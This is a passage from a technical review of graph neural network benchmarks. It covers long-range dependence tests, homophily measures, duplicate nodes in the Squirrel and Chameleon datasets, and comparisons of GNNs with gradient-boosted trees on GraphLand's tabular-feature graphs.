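Another experiment lowered the average share of links that join nodes of the same class from Cora's 0.81 to about 0.01, in steps of 0.2. All models did well at 0.81. When almost no links stayed within a class, even GNNs designed for that situation only slightly outperformed the MLP, which suggests that they had learned to largely ignore the edges. A test on Cora alone would not show this or the effect of class sizes.

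### Real graphs or generated ones

Bazhenov and colleagues agree that popular benchmarks cover little of the space of possible structures, but they oppose moving evaluation to artificial data. They value real data for its unbiased estimates and argue that it also shows what graph learning can do for industry. GraphWorld's results support part of their case, because the sharp changes in rank might well have appeared elsewhere if the generator had used different defaults or produced more triangles, whereas the structure of a road map doesn't depend on such choices.

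Maekawa and colleagues reply in effect that real graphs differ in several properties at once, so a researcher cannot tell which one caused a change in the results. GraphLand's H&M and Pokec graphs, for example, differ in average degree (461 and 27), local clustering (0.70 and 0.11), number of classes (21 and 183) and features, and any of these could explain why GAT, an attention model, leads the GCN by more on Pokec. Palowitch and colleagues add that companies can share artificial data without exposing anyone's records.

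As with GraphBench, which kind of graph is better depends on the question, but there is also an option between the two. GraphLand's three website datasets use the same real graph and almost the same features but have different targets. Researchers can also remove edges from a real graph, or limit how many steps away a model can draw information from, and measure the effect. Such experiments cannot give Cora the diameter of a road network without making it a different graph.

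### Tests of long-range dependence

Distance has received the most attention of these measures because message passing is known to handle it poorly. Information travels only one step per layer, and repeated averaging makes the representations of different nodes increasingly alike (over-smoothing). Information from a growing number of distant nodes also has to fit into a fixed-length representation (over-squashing). Graph transformers that connect every node with every other are one proposed solution, but showing their benefit requires tasks in which distant nodes matter.

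Dwivedi and colleagues published the Long Range Graph Benchmark (LRGB) in 2022, and it was supposed to supply long-range tasks. Its PascalVOC-SP dataset turns images into graphs whose nodes are small patches of similar pixels, and the task is to label each patch. In two others, Peptides-func and Peptides-struct, the task is to predict properties of whole molecules. They argued that the tasks were long-range based on the size and diameter of the graphs, knowledge of the subject, and the better scores of transformers.

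That last argument depends on fair tuning, because a gap between a transformer and a badly tuned GCN is no evidence about distance. In 2023 Tönshoff and colleagues reassessed the benchmark, searching for better settings and correcting how the data was normalised. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues report in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that this gave more accurate scores for the baselines, and that the GCN remained the best model on Peptides-struct, even against more elaborate ones. Ritzert's count of outdated scores, which was especially unfavourable to this suite, is consistent with these results.

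Bamberger and colleagues therefore measured distance directly. For a trained model, they calculate how much the output at node u changes when the features of each node v change slightly. They then average the distances, weighting each by this influence:

range(u) = Σ_v influence(v on u) × distance(u, v) / Σ_v influence(v on u)

If a node's own features have an influence of 6, its neighbours a total of 3, and nodes two steps away a total of 1, the range is (6 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2)/10, or 0.5 steps. An MLP always has a range of zero. On artificial tasks whose true range was known, a model's range approached the true value as its error approached zero.

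No model solves the real tasks perfectly, so Bamberger and colleagues checked whether models with a longer range also score higher. Longer-range models did score higher on PascalVOC-SP. Message-passing models had a range of two to three steps there, while the transformers, which included the best model, had a range of about ten. On the two peptide datasets the relation was reversed. Message-passing models had a range of about one step, and the transformers did worst. The two peptide tasks therefore appear to be mostly local, although they come from a benchmark for long-range methods. This evidence is limited to six kinds of model and is indirect, since a transformer may do badly for reasons unrelated to distance. Bamberger and colleagues also note that some later models with long-range connections improved results on Peptides-func, although those models gave special weight to near neighbours.

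Liang and colleagues built a task that depends on nodes up to a distance they chose in advance. Their City-Networks dataset contains the road networks of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with 114,000 to 569,000 junctions and diameters from 121 to 404. For each junction, they measure the road distance to the furthest junction within 16 steps. They sort the junctions by this distance and divide them into ten classes of equal size, which the model has to predict. Junctions on motorways tend to fall in the high classes and those in dense city centres in the low ones.

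They trained seven graph models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. On the road networks, every model improved with depth. On Cora and ogbn-arxiv, performance gradually declined, and on PascalVOC-SP it hardly changed. They calculated the average distance of influence in their 16-layer models, using a measure similar to Bamberger and colleagues'.

| Model | Paris | London | Cora | ogbn-arxiv | PascalVOC-SP |
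|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| GCNII | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Exphormer | 5.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

For most models, range differs clearly between the road networks and the citation networks, but GCNII, a GNN designed for many layers, had almost the same range on Paris as on ogbn-arxiv. PascalVOC-SP is harder to classify. Bamberger and colleagues consider it long-range to some degree because models with a wider view did better, while Liang and colleagues call it relatively short-range because extra layers helped little. Both results can hold if direct connections between distant patches help more than passing messages through many layers.

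Liang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why road networks tolerate deep models. Let λ be the share of the slowest-fading difference between nodes that survives one round of a GCN's averaging. They prove that λ is greater than

2√(d − 1)/d − (2/D)(1 + 2√(d − 1)/d)

where d is the highest degree in the graph and D its diameter. London, with d = 10 and D = 404, has a lower bound of 0.59. Cora, with d = 168 and D = 19, has one of only 0.03. But a low bound does not imply a low value. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* reports a related quantity for Cora, 1 − λ, of about 0.0036, which puts λ itself at 0.996. At that rate, 94 per cent of the slowest-fading difference would survive 16 layers. Over-smoothing may still harm deep models on Cora, since other differences fade faster, but the comparison of bounds doesn't show it.

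A more basic limit of City-Networks is that its labels depend on information from 16 steps away because Liang and colleagues defined them that way. The experiment shows that ordinary GNNs can use distant information when it helps with a task, which Cora could never have shown. It doesn't show that the things people want to know about roads depend on information from as far away. *OSM+* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant data, with a worldwide road graph of a billion nodes and recorded traffic for 31 cities. Testing models of different depths on such traffic would show how far away the useful information is.

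## Homophily: when neighbours share a label

Unlike degree, distance and clustering, homophily depends on a graph's labels as well as its edges. Its simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges that connect nodes with the same label. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues report values of 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for CiteSeer and 0.80 for PubMed in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020).

These values are high because the label is a paper's subject. The arXiv-year dataset has the same papers and citations as ogbn-arxiv, but its label is the period in which a paper appeared. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (Luan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an edge homophily of only 0.22 for arXiv-year.

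### Why averaging works under homophily

Suppose a graph has two equally common classes, A and B, and each node has one feature. The feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only a node's own feature, and predicts A when that feature is positive, is right 84.1 per cent of the time.

The classifier can instead use the average over a node and its four neighbours, which is what a GCN layer computes if every node has four links. If all five nodes belong to the same class, the average still centres on +1 or −1, but the noise shrinks by a factor of √5, to 0.45, and accuracy rises to 98.7 per cent. If each neighbour has only an 80 per cent chance of sharing the node's class, some averages mix the two classes and accuracy is 88.9 per cent. At about Cora's level of homophily, averaging therefore removes more noise than it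 adds.

### Spreading labels without a GNN

Homophily also makes the known labels of neighbours direct evidence of a node's own label. A GCN uses training labels only to fit its weights. Label propagation, an older method, ignores the features and spreads the known labels along the edges. Each unlabelled node takes the class that reaches it most strongly.

Huang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*, added the same idea to an ordinary classifier. Their method, Correct and Smooth, has three steps:

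1. Train a linear model or an MLP on the features alone, and predict class probabilities for every node.
2. Calculate the errors on the training nodes, spread them along the edges, and correct the other predictions accordingly. If the model gave several "theory" papers too low a probability of being about theory, this step raises that probability for the papers around them.
3. Put the true labels back on the training nodes and spread all the predictions along the edges.

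The spreading repeats one calculation until the values stop changing:

G ← (1 − α)G₀ + αSG

G₀ holds the starting values, S is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbours get. Neither of the last two steps requires training a neural network on the graph.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, features only | 73.9 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
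| Label propagation, no features | 86.5 | 70.6 | 83.7 |
| GCN | 85.8 | 73.7 | 88.1 |
| Linear model with Correct and Smooth | 88.6 | 76.3 | 90.0 |
| Best published GNN at the time | 88.5 | 78.0 | 90.3 |

Label propagation beat the GCN on Cora without using the papers' text. A linear model with Correct and Smooth outperformed the GCN on all three networks and came close to the best published GNNs.

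However, Huang and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the papers, which makes spreading labels much easier. If the training papers are a random sample, a paper with four links has at least one labelled neighbour 97 per cent of the time. At the standard Cora split's label rate of 5.2 per cent, this falls to 19 per cent. The method can still work with fewer labels if nodes have many neighbours. On ogbn-products, where the average product has about 50 links and the label rate is low, the method raised an MLP's accuracy from 63.4 to 84.2 per cent, while the best GNN at the time reached 82.6 per cent. Bazhenov and colleagues cite the success of such simple methods as a reason for benchmarks to include non-homophilous graphs.

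### How edge homophily misleads

Edge homophily can be high even when the edges are unrelated to the labels. Suppose 10 per cent of the accounts in a network are fraudulent and the edges join accounts at random. Both ends of an edge are legitimate with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and both are fraudulent with probability 0.1² = 0.01. Edge homophily is therefore 0.82, slightly higher than Cora's. But 90 per cent of an account's neighbours are legitimate whether or not the account is fraudulent, so a neighbour's label doesn't help identify fraud.

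Platonov, Diskin and colleagues built the questions dataset from a question-and-answer website for *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023). An edge joins two users if one answered the other's question, and the task is to predict which users remained active. Because 97 per cent of them did, edge homophily is high, at 0.84.

The number of classes matters as well. With random edges and classes of equal size, edge homophily is 0.5 for two classes and only 0.07 for fifteen. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, therefore proposed unbiased homophily, which corrects for both the number of classes and their sizes. Let c_i be the share of all edges that have both ends in class i, h the sum of these shares (which is edge homophily), and s the sum of their square roots. Then

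unbiased homophily = (s² − 1) / (s² + 1 − 2h)

In the fraud example, the shares are 0.81 and 0.01, so s = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and unbiased homophily is 0. If the same 82 per cent of edges were split evenly between two classes, each share would be 0.41, s² would be 1.64, and unbiased homophily would be 0.64.

The measure is 1 if every edge stays within a class, 0 if edges form independently of class, and −1 if no edge stays within a class. Its one flaw is that it gives −1 whenever only one class has internal edges, however many of those edges there are. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider this case rare in real data, but it could occur in a fraud dataset in which no two fraudsters share a link.

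| Dataset | Classes | Edge homophily | Unbiased homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 15 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Cora | 7 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| PubMed | 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| questions | 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Edge homophily and unbiased homophily have different scales, so a value on one should never be compared with a value on the other. Bazhenov and colleagues report an unbiased homophily of 0.69 for GraphLand's dataset of fraudulent reviewers. This should be compared with Cora's unbiased homophily of 0.92, since comparing it with Cora's edge homophily of 0.81 makes the difference look small. The unbiased homophily of GraphLand's classification datasets ranges from 0.10 for Toloka bans, which is weakly homophilous, to 0.98 for Pokec regions, which is more homophilous than Cora.

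### Do GNNs fail without homophily?

Zhu and colleagues argued that many GNNs rely on homophily. They generated graphs of 1,490 nodes in five classes, took the features from Cora, and varied edge homophily from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy at two of these levels.

| Model | Homophily 0.1 | Homophily 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| GAT | 33.1 | 84.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 | 85.1 |
| MLP | 74.9 | 71.7 |
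| H2GCN | 76.9 | 88.3 |

At the low level of homophily, the GCN scored less than half as much as the MLP. GraphSAGE came within 2 points of the MLP, so not all ordinary GNNs failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models treat a node's own features. GraphSAGE keeps them separate, while the GCN averages them with the neighbours' features. Their own model, H2GCN, also keeps them separate. It handles direct neighbours and nodes two steps away separately too, and passes the output of every layer to the final classifier.

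Neighbours from other classes can still be informative, as the example with classes A and B shows. The next table gives the accuracy of two classifiers as the probability that a neighbour shares the node's class varies. The first uses the plain average of the features of the node and its four neighbours. The second starts from the node's own feature and can add the neighbours' features, subtract them or leave them out.

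| Chance that a neighbour shares the class | Plain average | Neighbours treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 80% | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 50% | 62.9 | 84.1 |
| 20% | 70.1 | 88.9 |
| 0% | 91.0 | 98.7 |

When all neighbours come from the other class, the average usually has the wrong sign, and training corrects this by learning a negative weight. The plain average then reaches 91.0 per cent accuracy, better than the 84.1 per cent from the node's own feature alone. It falls short of 98.7 per cent because the node's own feature cancels part of the evidence from its neighbours. The second classifier avoids this by subtracting the neighbours' features. Averaging does worst in the table when 50 per cent of neighbours share the node's class, because the neighbours then carry no information about the class and only dilute the node's own feature. GraphWorld's model rankings also shifted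 most sharply near a homophily of 0.5, although its graphs usually had more than two classes.

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. Every model except the GCN and GAT did better at a homophily of 0 than at levels between 0.1 and 0.3. They also mention dating networks, where most links join people of opposite genders. With gender as the label, edge homophily would be close to zero, yet one neighbour's gender would be nearly enough to predict a person's own.

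Platonov and colleagues measure this kind of evidence by label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's label that knowing a neighbour's label removes. It is 1 if every edge joins class A to class B, and 0 in the random fraud network. They cite several papers in which standard GNNs did well on some non-homophilous graphs, including *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma and colleagues, 2022), but say those results came mainly from synthetic or partly synthetic data.

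The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues showed that a plain GCN can fail badly when homophily is low, while Ma and colleagues showed that low homophily does not always make a standard GNN fail. Finding out how often it does in practice requires testing on real graphs, and for several years the ones researchers had were poor.

### The first non-homophilous benchmark

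In 2020 Pei and colleagues assembled six non-homophilous graphs to test a new model, Geom-GCN, and these became the standard benchmark for models designed for such graphs. Three of them, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, contain web pages from university computer science departments, and the task is to classify each page as a student, project, course, staff or faculty page. Actor links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. Squirrel and Chameleon consist of linked Wikipedia articles, which Pei and colleagues divided into five classes by monthly traffic.

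The university graphs are tiny, with 183 to 251 pages each. Testing on 20 per cent of Texas means testing on about 37 pages, so each page is worth 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 6.6 points, five times as large as on Cora's standard test set. One of the five classes in Texas has a single page, so a model cannot both learn the class and be tested on it.

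Platonov and colleagues found a worse problem in Squirrel and Chameleon: many articles had exactly the same traffic figure and the same neighbours. In Squirrel, 48 nodes all averaged 370,193 monthly visits and had the same 15 neighbours. The team counted 2,978 duplicates among Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 among Chameleon's 2,277. A random split puts copies of the same article in both the training and test sets, so a model can find the right label by recognising a list of neighbours it has already seen.

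They removed the duplicates and tested 17 models on the original and cleaned graphs. All the models in the table except the GCN were designed for non-homophilous graphs.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, cleaned | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 | 77.9 | 40.6 |
| GloGNN | 61.2 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 41.9 |
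| H2GCN | 29.5 | 35.1 | 46.3 | 26.8 |
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 40.9 |

FSGNN was the most accurate model on the original Squirrel and Chameleon graphs. On the cleaned graphs, it fell to tenth on Squirrel and fourth on Chameleon, while the GCN rose from sixth to second on Squirrel and from tenth to third on Chameleon. Cleaning removed more than half of the nodes, so less training data could explain some of the losses. But the GCN's accuracy on Squirrel did not fall, which suggests that FSGNN's 33-point loss there came mostly from removing the duplicates.

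The new ranking is much less certain than the sharp drop in the old scores. FAGCN, a specialised model, came first on both cleaned graphs, but on Chameleon it led the GCN by one point, and the standard deviations of their scores across splits were 2.7 and 4.1 points. The experiment shows that several published advantages depended on duplicates, but it gives little evidence about which kind of model is better.

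### Standard and specialised models on new data

To compare them properly, Platonov and colleagues built five larger datasets with 10,000 to 49,000 nodes. The table reports accuracy for the first two datasets and ROC-AUC for the other three. The column for results without edges shows ResNet, an MLP with residual (skip) connections.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Unbiased homophily | Without edges | Best standard GNN | Best specialised GNN |
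|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | Grammatical role of each word in an article | −0.49 | 65.9 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| amazon-ratings | Range of a product's average rating | 0.28 | 45.9 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| minesweeper | Which cells of a grid contain mines | 0.01 | 50.9 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| tolokers | Whether a project banned a worker | 0.10 | 73.0 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| questions | Whether a user remained active | 0.06 | 70.3 | 78.1 | 78.9 |

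Across the five datasets, standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places. FSGNN took the other two, coming first on questions and second on amazon-ratings. H2GCN did worse than ResNet on three of the datasets. Platonov and colleagues conclude that the recent progress of specialised models was "largely illusionary".

That verdict depends on what counts as a standard GNN. The ones behind it all had skip connections, normalisation and a small MLP after each round of averaging. With these additions, a GCN scored 73.7 on roman-empire, a non-homophilous graph, ahead of ResNet. On the same splits, Luan and colleagues' plain GCN scored 48.9, far behind an MLP at 66.0. A likely reason for the gap between the two GCNs is that skip connections let a node's own features bypass the averaging.

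The results support part of Zhu and colleagues' argument, even though H2GCN itself did poorly. When Platonov and colleagues changed GAT to keep a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, accuracy on roman-empire rose from 80.9 to 88.8 per cent. The same change helped on amazon-ratings and minesweeper, made almost no difference on tolokers, and slightly lowered the score on questions.

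Minesweeper shows a limit of every measure based on labels. The mines are placed at random, so neither homophily nor label informativeness indicates that the edges are useful. But half of the cells have a feature that gives the number of mines around them, as in the computer game. A GNN can combine these counts from neighbouring cells to locate the mines, while a model without edges does little better than guessing. Delarue and colleagues likewise argue that label homophily alone cannot explain how well GNNs perform, and propose also measuring how similar the features of linked nodes are.

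The five datasets are better for comparing models than for predicting how they will perform in practice. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that minesweeper is artificial, that roman-empire is partly artificial, and that tolokers and questions lack node information that the original sources may have held. GraphLand's version of the Toloka data adds some of the missing information.

### Later re-evaluations

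In a 2025 NeurIPS study, Luan and colleagues tested 11 specialised models on 27 datasets. To find out where message passing hurts, they compared a GCN with an MLP of the same depth. They also compared SGC, which is a GCN without non-linear functions, with a one-layer network that ignores the edges. On the 21 datasets they classed as non-homophilous, using the edges lowered scores in both comparisons on ten, raised them in both on six, and had mixed effects on five. Low homophily alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a simple GNN will beat an MLP.

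They classify the questions, minesweeper and tolokers datasets as homophilous because edge homophily exceeds 0.5, even though unbiased homophily is close to zero for questions and minesweeper and only 0.10 for tolokers.

They then compared the specialised models with the best of the four simple ones on each dataset, a demanding standard because the best simple model could differ between datasets. Luan and colleagues name only three specialised models with a better average rank than the best simple model's 5.85: ACM-GCN (2.85), FSGNN (4.39) and GloGNN (5.55). FAGCN was nearly level at 5.71. GloGNN ran out of memory on seven datasets, which its average excludes.

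ACM-GCN's large lead suggests specialised designs can help, but Luan and several of his co-authors had developed that model, and they report the best result among its many variants. The study also compared it only with plain GNNs. On roman-empire it scored 71.9, well above the simple models in the study but far below the 88.8 that Platonov and colleagues had obtained on the same splits with a modified GAT.

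Ritzert's 2026 collection of published scores indicates that the old benchmark is a poor test of such models. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results on Cornell, the best MLP score published anywhere is higher than the score of every other method in the paper. Some of those MLP scores are probably lucky, because the test sets are so small. Larger datasets reduce that problem, but researchers may still neglect to tune the methods they compare against. For amazon-ratings, one of the replacements, Ritzert found that 45 per cent of results tables understated the performance of at least one existing method.

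## Node features: text against tables of numbers and categories

Results also depend on the node features, which nearly always come from text in the standard benchmarks. Shops, map services and advertisers usually have tables of counts, shares, prices and categories for their nodes instead.

### What the columns contain

Cora's word features are all of the same kind, with no missing entries, while the features that Bazhenov and colleagues collected for GraphLand are much more mixed.

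| Node | Examples of numerical features | Examples of categorical features |
|---|---|---|
| Road segment | Length; coordinates of both ends | Ends with a crosswalk or not; restricted for trucks or not |
| Toloka worker | Approved tasks; skipped tasks | Education level |
| Reviewer of places | Share of negative reviews | Browser |
| Website | Number of videos | On free hosting or not |

Liu and colleagues describe such columns as skewed and noisy. A neural network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so at the start of training a count of approved tasks that runs into the thousands far outweighs a share between 0 and 1. The usual remedy, standard scaling, subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, but it works badly on skewed columns. Suppose 99 workers have between 0 and 20 approved tasks, with an average of 10, and one worker has 10,000. After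 scaling, that one worker has a value of about 10 and the other 99 lie between −0.11 and −0.09, so the network can barely distinguish them. A quantile transformation uses each value's rank instead, which spreads the 99 out again. Bazhenov and colleagues tried both kinds of scaling for their neural networks and chose between them by performance on the validation nodes.

Categories need different treatment from numbers. If browsers were coded as 1, 2 and 3, averaging one neighbour with browser 1 and another with browser 3 would give the same result as averaging two users of browser 2. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own column of 0s and 1s, whose average is the share of neighbours in that category. Tables can also have missing entries, such as the age of a user who hasn't stated it, and filling these with 0 would record a false value. Word counts don't have this problem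 because a word that never occurs in an abstract has a count of 0.

### Why text fits into one shared space

A language model can turn any passage of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Paper abstracts and product descriptions can therefore share a feature space, so a graph neural network trained on one text-attributed graph can at least take the features of another as input.

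The columns of two tables have no such common space. The third column may be the length of a road in one graph and the number of skipped tasks in another. Standard methods such as principal component analysis can compress every table to the same number of columns, but Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* that the columns still don't match in meaning. They add that current language models cannot process such numbers and categories effectively, though they don't test this. The problem is most serious for graph foundation models, which have to handle columns that were not in their training data. Researchers who test only on text-attributed graphs can overlook it.

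Larger benchmarks still rely mostly on text features. Of the twelve datasets in Liu and colleagues' clustering benchmark, nine have textual features, including Cora and all four from OGB. The three with tabular features all come from GraphLand. *Boost then Convolve* (Ivanov and Prokhorenkova, 2021) describes a paper's features in ogbn-arxiv as 128 numbers, the average of the word vectors for its title and abstract. Bazhenov and colleagues write that OGB's node datasets provide only textual descriptions, though ogbn-proteins is an exception. It adds little variety, since Platonov and colleagues list it among the datasets with few or no node features.

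Ivanov and Prokhorenkova found too few public datasets for testing node classification with features that mix numbers and categories. They made two of their own by taking graphs with numerical targets and dividing the targets into classes.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Companies often use gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) for tables of this kind. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions about single features, such as whether a road segment is longer than 500 metres, and gives all the examples that reach the same end point (a leaf) the same prediction. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which is fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones:

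new prediction = old prediction + ε × output of the next tree

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps any one tree from changing too much.

Suppose the true speeds on four roads are 60, 50, 30 and 20 kilometres an hour, an average of 40. Predicting 40 for all of them leaves errors of 20, 10, −10 and −20. If the first tree splits the two fast roads from the two slow ones, its leaves hold the average errors, 15 and −15. Adding ε = 0.1 times these values changes the predictions to 41.5 for the fast roads and 38.5 for the slow ones. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, perhaps splitting on a different feature.

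A threshold question depends only on the order of the values, so a column's units and skew don't matter. Among the 100 workers, a tree can separate those with more than 12 approved tasks from the rest whether the largest value is 25 or 10,000. Ivanov and Prokhorenkova also say that trees handle missing values and features with many categories well. On a graph, however, an ordinary tree model treats every node as an independent row and ignores the edges.

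### Giving the trees a graph

Ivanov and Prokhorenkova tried to overcome this by training trees and a GNN together. To their knowledge, theirs was the first systematic study of GBDT on graph data. Their model, BGNN, repeats a cycle:

1. Train a batch of trees on the node features.
2. Pass the trees' predictions to a GNN as node features.
3. Train the GNN for some steps, adjusting these input features as well as its weights so as to reduce the error.
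4. Train the next batch of trees to reproduce the adjustments to the features.

On four graphs with both numerical and categorical node features, BGNN's root mean squared error was 4 to 14 per cent lower than GAT's alone. On a graph of Wikipedia articles with words as features, it was 7 per cent higher. The evidence was limited, since one of the four graphs, built from advertising data, had only 1,297 nodes, and the gain there was smaller than the variation between splits.

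GraphLand uses a simpler method, neighbourhood feature aggregation, which adds columns about a node's direct neighbours to the table before any training. For each numerical feature, it adds the mean, maximum and minimum among the neighbours, leaving out missing values. For each categorical feature, it adds the share of neighbours in every category. Suppose a Toloka worker has worked on the same tasks as four others:

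| Neighbour | Skipped tasks | Education |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Higher |
| Second | 10 | Higher |
| Third | Missing | Secondary |
| Fourth | 6 | Basic |

The three known counts have a mean of 6, a maximum of 10 and a minimum of 2. Filling in the missing count with 0 would have lowered the mean to 4.5 and the minimum to 0. The shares are 0.5 for higher education and 0.25 each for secondary and basic. The worker's row now has eight entries instead of two, and any method for tables can use it.

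The new columns lose some information. For example, they would be the same if the second and fourth neighbours swapped education levels, so that the worker who skipped ten tasks had only a basic education. An attention-based GNN can weight a neighbour by its combination of features. The columns also leave out everything beyond the first hop and the number of neighbours, which may matter for predicting a streamer's views. In *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) treat this aggregation as the one-hop case of a more general method. An MLP using that method matched GNNs on most standard benchmarks.

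### GraphLand's comparison

Bazhenov and colleagues compared trees and GNNs in the transductive setting, using random splits with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tested three GBDT implementations: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. They also added the aggregated columns to the inputs of an MLP and of LightGBM, which was among their fastest models.

The tuning was uneven. Each tree method had 100 trials of an automated search. The search for the GNNs covered five learning rates, three dropout values, the two ways of scaling the features and, for numerical targets, whether to scale the target. The GNNs all had three layers and, except on the largest graphs, a width of 512, because early experiments suggested that depth and width made little difference.

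The table shows four of the fourteen datasets, with all scores multiplied by 100. The scores are average precision for Toloka bans (tolokers-2), accuracy for H&M categories, and R-squared for speeds on the smaller road network (city-roads-M) and for art platform views.

| Model | Toloka bans | H&M category | Road speed | Art platform views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 41.2 | 37.7 | 54.8 | 29.7 |
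| LightGBM | 44.6 | 39.7 | 57.8 | 32.5 |
| MLP with aggregation | 48.1 | 48.7 | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| LightGBM with aggregation | 56.2 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| GCN | 51.3 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 53.7 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 49.8 |
| GAT | 53.8 | 68.0 | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Graph transformer | 54.5 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 54.2 |

Aggregation raised LightGBM's score by 3 points on road speed and by 24 on art platform views. With the same aggregated columns, LightGBM beat the MLP by 3 to 8 points on all four datasets. Road speed provides the weakest evidence for GNNs, because XGBoost matched the best GNN there, scoring 59.1 without using the edges.

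Across all fourteen datasets, LightGBM with aggregation had the highest score on five, an attention-based GNN (GAT or the transformer) on eight, and the GCN on one. Bazhenov and colleagues write that LightGBM won on four, but their table of scores shows five. LightGBM could not have won on the three website datasets because it exceeded the 24-hour limit.

They conclude that trees with aggregated columns are strong baselines, especially for numerical targets, but that GNNs are still better on most datasets. They attribute the trees' wins to better handling of numerical features and targets. They argue that the aggregated columns alone cannot explain these wins, because GNNs beat the MLP with aggregation on the same datasets. This is true of the best GNN on each dataset, although GraphSAGE did slightly worse than that MLP on road speed and art platform views. They also conclude from the success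 of GAT and the transformer that weighting neighbours by their content matters for industrial data. The best evidence for this is the result on H&M categories, where the transformer beat LightGBM with aggregation by almost 13 points and the GCN by more than 7.

Increasing the share of nodes used for training to half changed some of the results. LightGBM with aggregation still led on road speed, at 72.1 against 70.5 for the best GNN, but GAT overtook it on Toloka bans, by 63.8 to 62.2. LightGBM with aggregation was also less robust to time than the GCN in predicting Twitch views. Its score fell from 62.1 on the random split to 43.6 on the temporal split and 24.8 in the inductive setting, while the GCN's fell from 77.1 to 68.2 and 63.6. The inductive drop may occur because the aggregated columns change as users gain neighbours. On H&M prices, however, LightGBM with aggregation held up about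 as well as GAT.

### The same split with retuned GNNs

In June 2026 Platonov and colleagues published new GNN scores on the same low-label split for the ten GraphLand datasets with fewer than a million nodes. They ran 100 trials for each GNN on each dataset, searching over depth (one to ten layers), width, normalisation and other settings as well as learning rate and dropout. They tested each of the four GNNs in two versions, one from the 2023 study of non-homophilous graphs and one from Luo and colleagues' study of classic GNNs. They wanted to compare GNNs with pretrained graph foundation models, and the best foundation model came first on all ten datasets. They did not include trees in the comparison.

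The next table sets their best GNN score beside the earlier scores, for the five datasets where trees had led.

| Task | LightGBM with aggregation | Best GNN in GraphLand | Best retuned GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toloka bans | 56.16 | 54.50 | 58.94 |
| Fraudulent reviewers | 78.33 | 77.82 | 78.53 |
| Speed, smaller road network | 61.00 | 59.11 | 60.22 |
| Speed, larger road network | 55.26 | 53.43 | 55.34 |
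| Art platform views | 56.55 | 55.99 | 58.87 |

The retuned GNNs overtook the trees by more than 2 points on Toloka bans and art platform views, and matched them on fraudulent reviewers and the larger road network. The trees kept a lead only on the smaller road network, by 0.8 points. Much of the trees' advantage in GraphLand therefore came from its narrower search for GNN settings.

The two sets of scores are easier to compare than most because they use the same training and test nodes, the same measures and averages over ten runs, and several of the same people produced them. But the last column shows the best of eight GNNs, chosen after the test, while the trees have a single entry. Someone who had chosen in advance the GNN with the best average rank, a version of GAT, would have scored 59.7 on the smaller road network, 53.8 on the larger one and 55.0 on art platform views, behind the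 trees on all three.

Small differences between the papers are also unreliable. On click-through rate, GAT scored 33.2 in GraphLand, but the best retuned GNN scored 32.4, 0.8 points lower, despite the wider search. The trees' lead on the smaller road network is also 0.8 points, so it is only weak evidence that they do better there.

Neither paper tested the strongest tree models. On the smaller road network, XGBoost beat LightGBM by 1.4 points when neither used the edges, so it might also have done better with aggregation. Adding columns for a second hop might have helped further. The comparison is good evidence that well-tuned GNNs can match or beat LightGBM with one-hop columns on most of these datasets, but it doesn't show whether GNNs or trees are better on the road networks or for detecting fraudulent reviewers.

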